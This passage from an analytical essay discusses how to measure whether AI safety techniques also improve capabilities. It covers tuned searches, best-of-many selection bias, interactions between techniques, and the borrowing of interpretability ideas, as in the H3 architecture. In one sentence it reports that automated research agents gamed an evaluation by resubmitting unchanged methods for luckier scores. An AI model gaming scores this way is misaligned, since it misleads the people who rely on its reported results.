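People who develop a safety technique choose its settings for safety, so the capability effect they report may understate how much the technique could improve capabilities. Inference-time intervention raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU accuracy by 4.5 points with settings chosen on TruthfulQA, and choosing them on MMLU would probably have raised it further.

In the tuned version of the experiment, the team searches for the settings, data and combinations that raise capabilities most, with no regard for safety. The baseline needs an equal search, because someone who wanted capabilities and didn't have the technique would put the same effort into ordinary methods.

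A team should also retrain the best-scoring version of a technique with new seeds and test it on questions not used in the search. If 20 settings all have no effect and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of the 20 will still score about 0.37 points above their true average. Chen and colleagues note that their best methods' safety scores have this bias, since each is the best of roughly 150. Their agents also exploited it. Of the 39 methods that the team flagged as cheating, 26 were unchanged methods resubmitted to get a luckier score.

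Automated researchers make such a search much cheaper. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees. The same kind of search could target capabilities if the evaluator rewarded capability scores instead of safety scores.

A successful search can do harm because it shows how to make a model more capable. A team can limit the harm by searching only on small models and publishing the size of the gain without the settings that produced it. But small models may understate the gain for the reasons above, and a team that is already sure its technique raises capabilities learns little from measuring how large the gain could be. The search is most useful when ordinary use shows an effect near zero and the team wants to claim that the technique is harmless.

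### Combination with later techniques

Even a careful ablation tests a technique only with the methods that exist at the time. Let U be another technique. The interaction between T and U is

C(M+T+U) − C(M+T) − C(M+U) + C(M)

Suppose M scores 60.0, T alone raises the score to 60.2, U alone to 63.0, and both together to 66.0. T looks nearly harmless by itself, but the interaction is 2.8 points, and a developer who already uses U gains 3 points from adding T.

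Gundlach and colleagues' result, 7.9 instead of 21.7, shows that advances can also add less together than they do apart. The published gains collected in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* include cases of both kinds. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth about 5 times the compute on science benchmarks and more than 67 times on maths benchmarks. When the developers also let the model answer repeatedly and took the most common answer, the figures were more than 6 and more than 2,000. The second method added little in science and may have added a great deal in maths. (Most of these figures are lower limits, so their ratios are only rough.)

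A safety team should at least try its technique on a model that already has the standard training for chat and reasoning, to measure how the technique interacts with the methods developers use today. It can't measure interactions with methods that haven't been invented yet. For instance, step-by-step supervision of a model's reasoning became more useful to developers once models had learned to write long solutions.

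### Reuse of ideas

An ablation is even less informative when other people borrow an idea instead of the technique itself. For example, interpretability research studies the computations inside trained models. Reading a model's activations doesn't change its parameters, so it doesn't affect that model's capabilities, but what researchers learn may still help somebody design a better model.

In 2023, safety researchers debated whether to publish such findings. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* gave reasons to keep some of the work private, but left open whether they outweigh the benefits of publishing. Some proposed that trusted researchers in different organisations share results among themselves and promise not to use them to push capabilities. A reply to the post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* accepted that people should hold back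 work they strongly suspect of advancing capabilities, but doubted that interpretability deserves more caution than other research.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) introduced H3, an architecture meant to handle longer texts than transformers can. It replaces most of a transformer's attention with a state space model, a component that keeps a running summary of what it has read. To find out which abilities the replacement needed, the designers trained two-layer models on artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to remember which token had followed a special marker and reproduce it when the marker appeared again. The task is named after induction heads, attention heads that complete repeated patterns, which interpretability researchers had described in transformers. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of interpretability research advancing capabilities,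 a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical.

Commenters on the case study drew opposite conclusions from it. One knew of other authors who had credited interpretability for an advance, but knew of no such advance that had reached the best models or lasted as models grew. Another replied that interpretability had improved alignment just as rarely, and that papers using it for capabilities were better and far more numerous than those using it for alignment. The second commenter traced the capability papers to Anthropic's research on transformer circuits, the small networks of components inside a model that carry out particular tasks.

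Counting papers can't settle whether a technique advances capabilities. Only two of Zhao and colleagues' 19 published changes gave a clear improvement, and one of those failed at a larger size, so a paper that credits interpretability for a better architecture is poor evidence that the architecture is better. A commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a post from October 2024, also warned against relying on papers that introduce a technique, and thought that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened anyway.

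The rarity of lasting advances is only partly reassuring, though. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move to the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gains in efficiency (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. If progress is this concentrated, a long record of borrowed ideas that came to nothing is only weak evidence that none will matter, as the sceptical commenter on H3 also conceded.

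Measuring the effect of the induction-head research on H3 would require knowing what H3's designers would have built without it. They might have used other tests and arrived at the same architecture, or noticed the need for this ability on their own. No experiment on finished models can show what would have happened, and the same is true of the wider effects of RLHF on investment and adoption. Before publishing, a researcher can at least ask whether a finding points to a specific change that would make models better or cheaper to train. If it does, someone can make that change and test it with an ordinary ablation.
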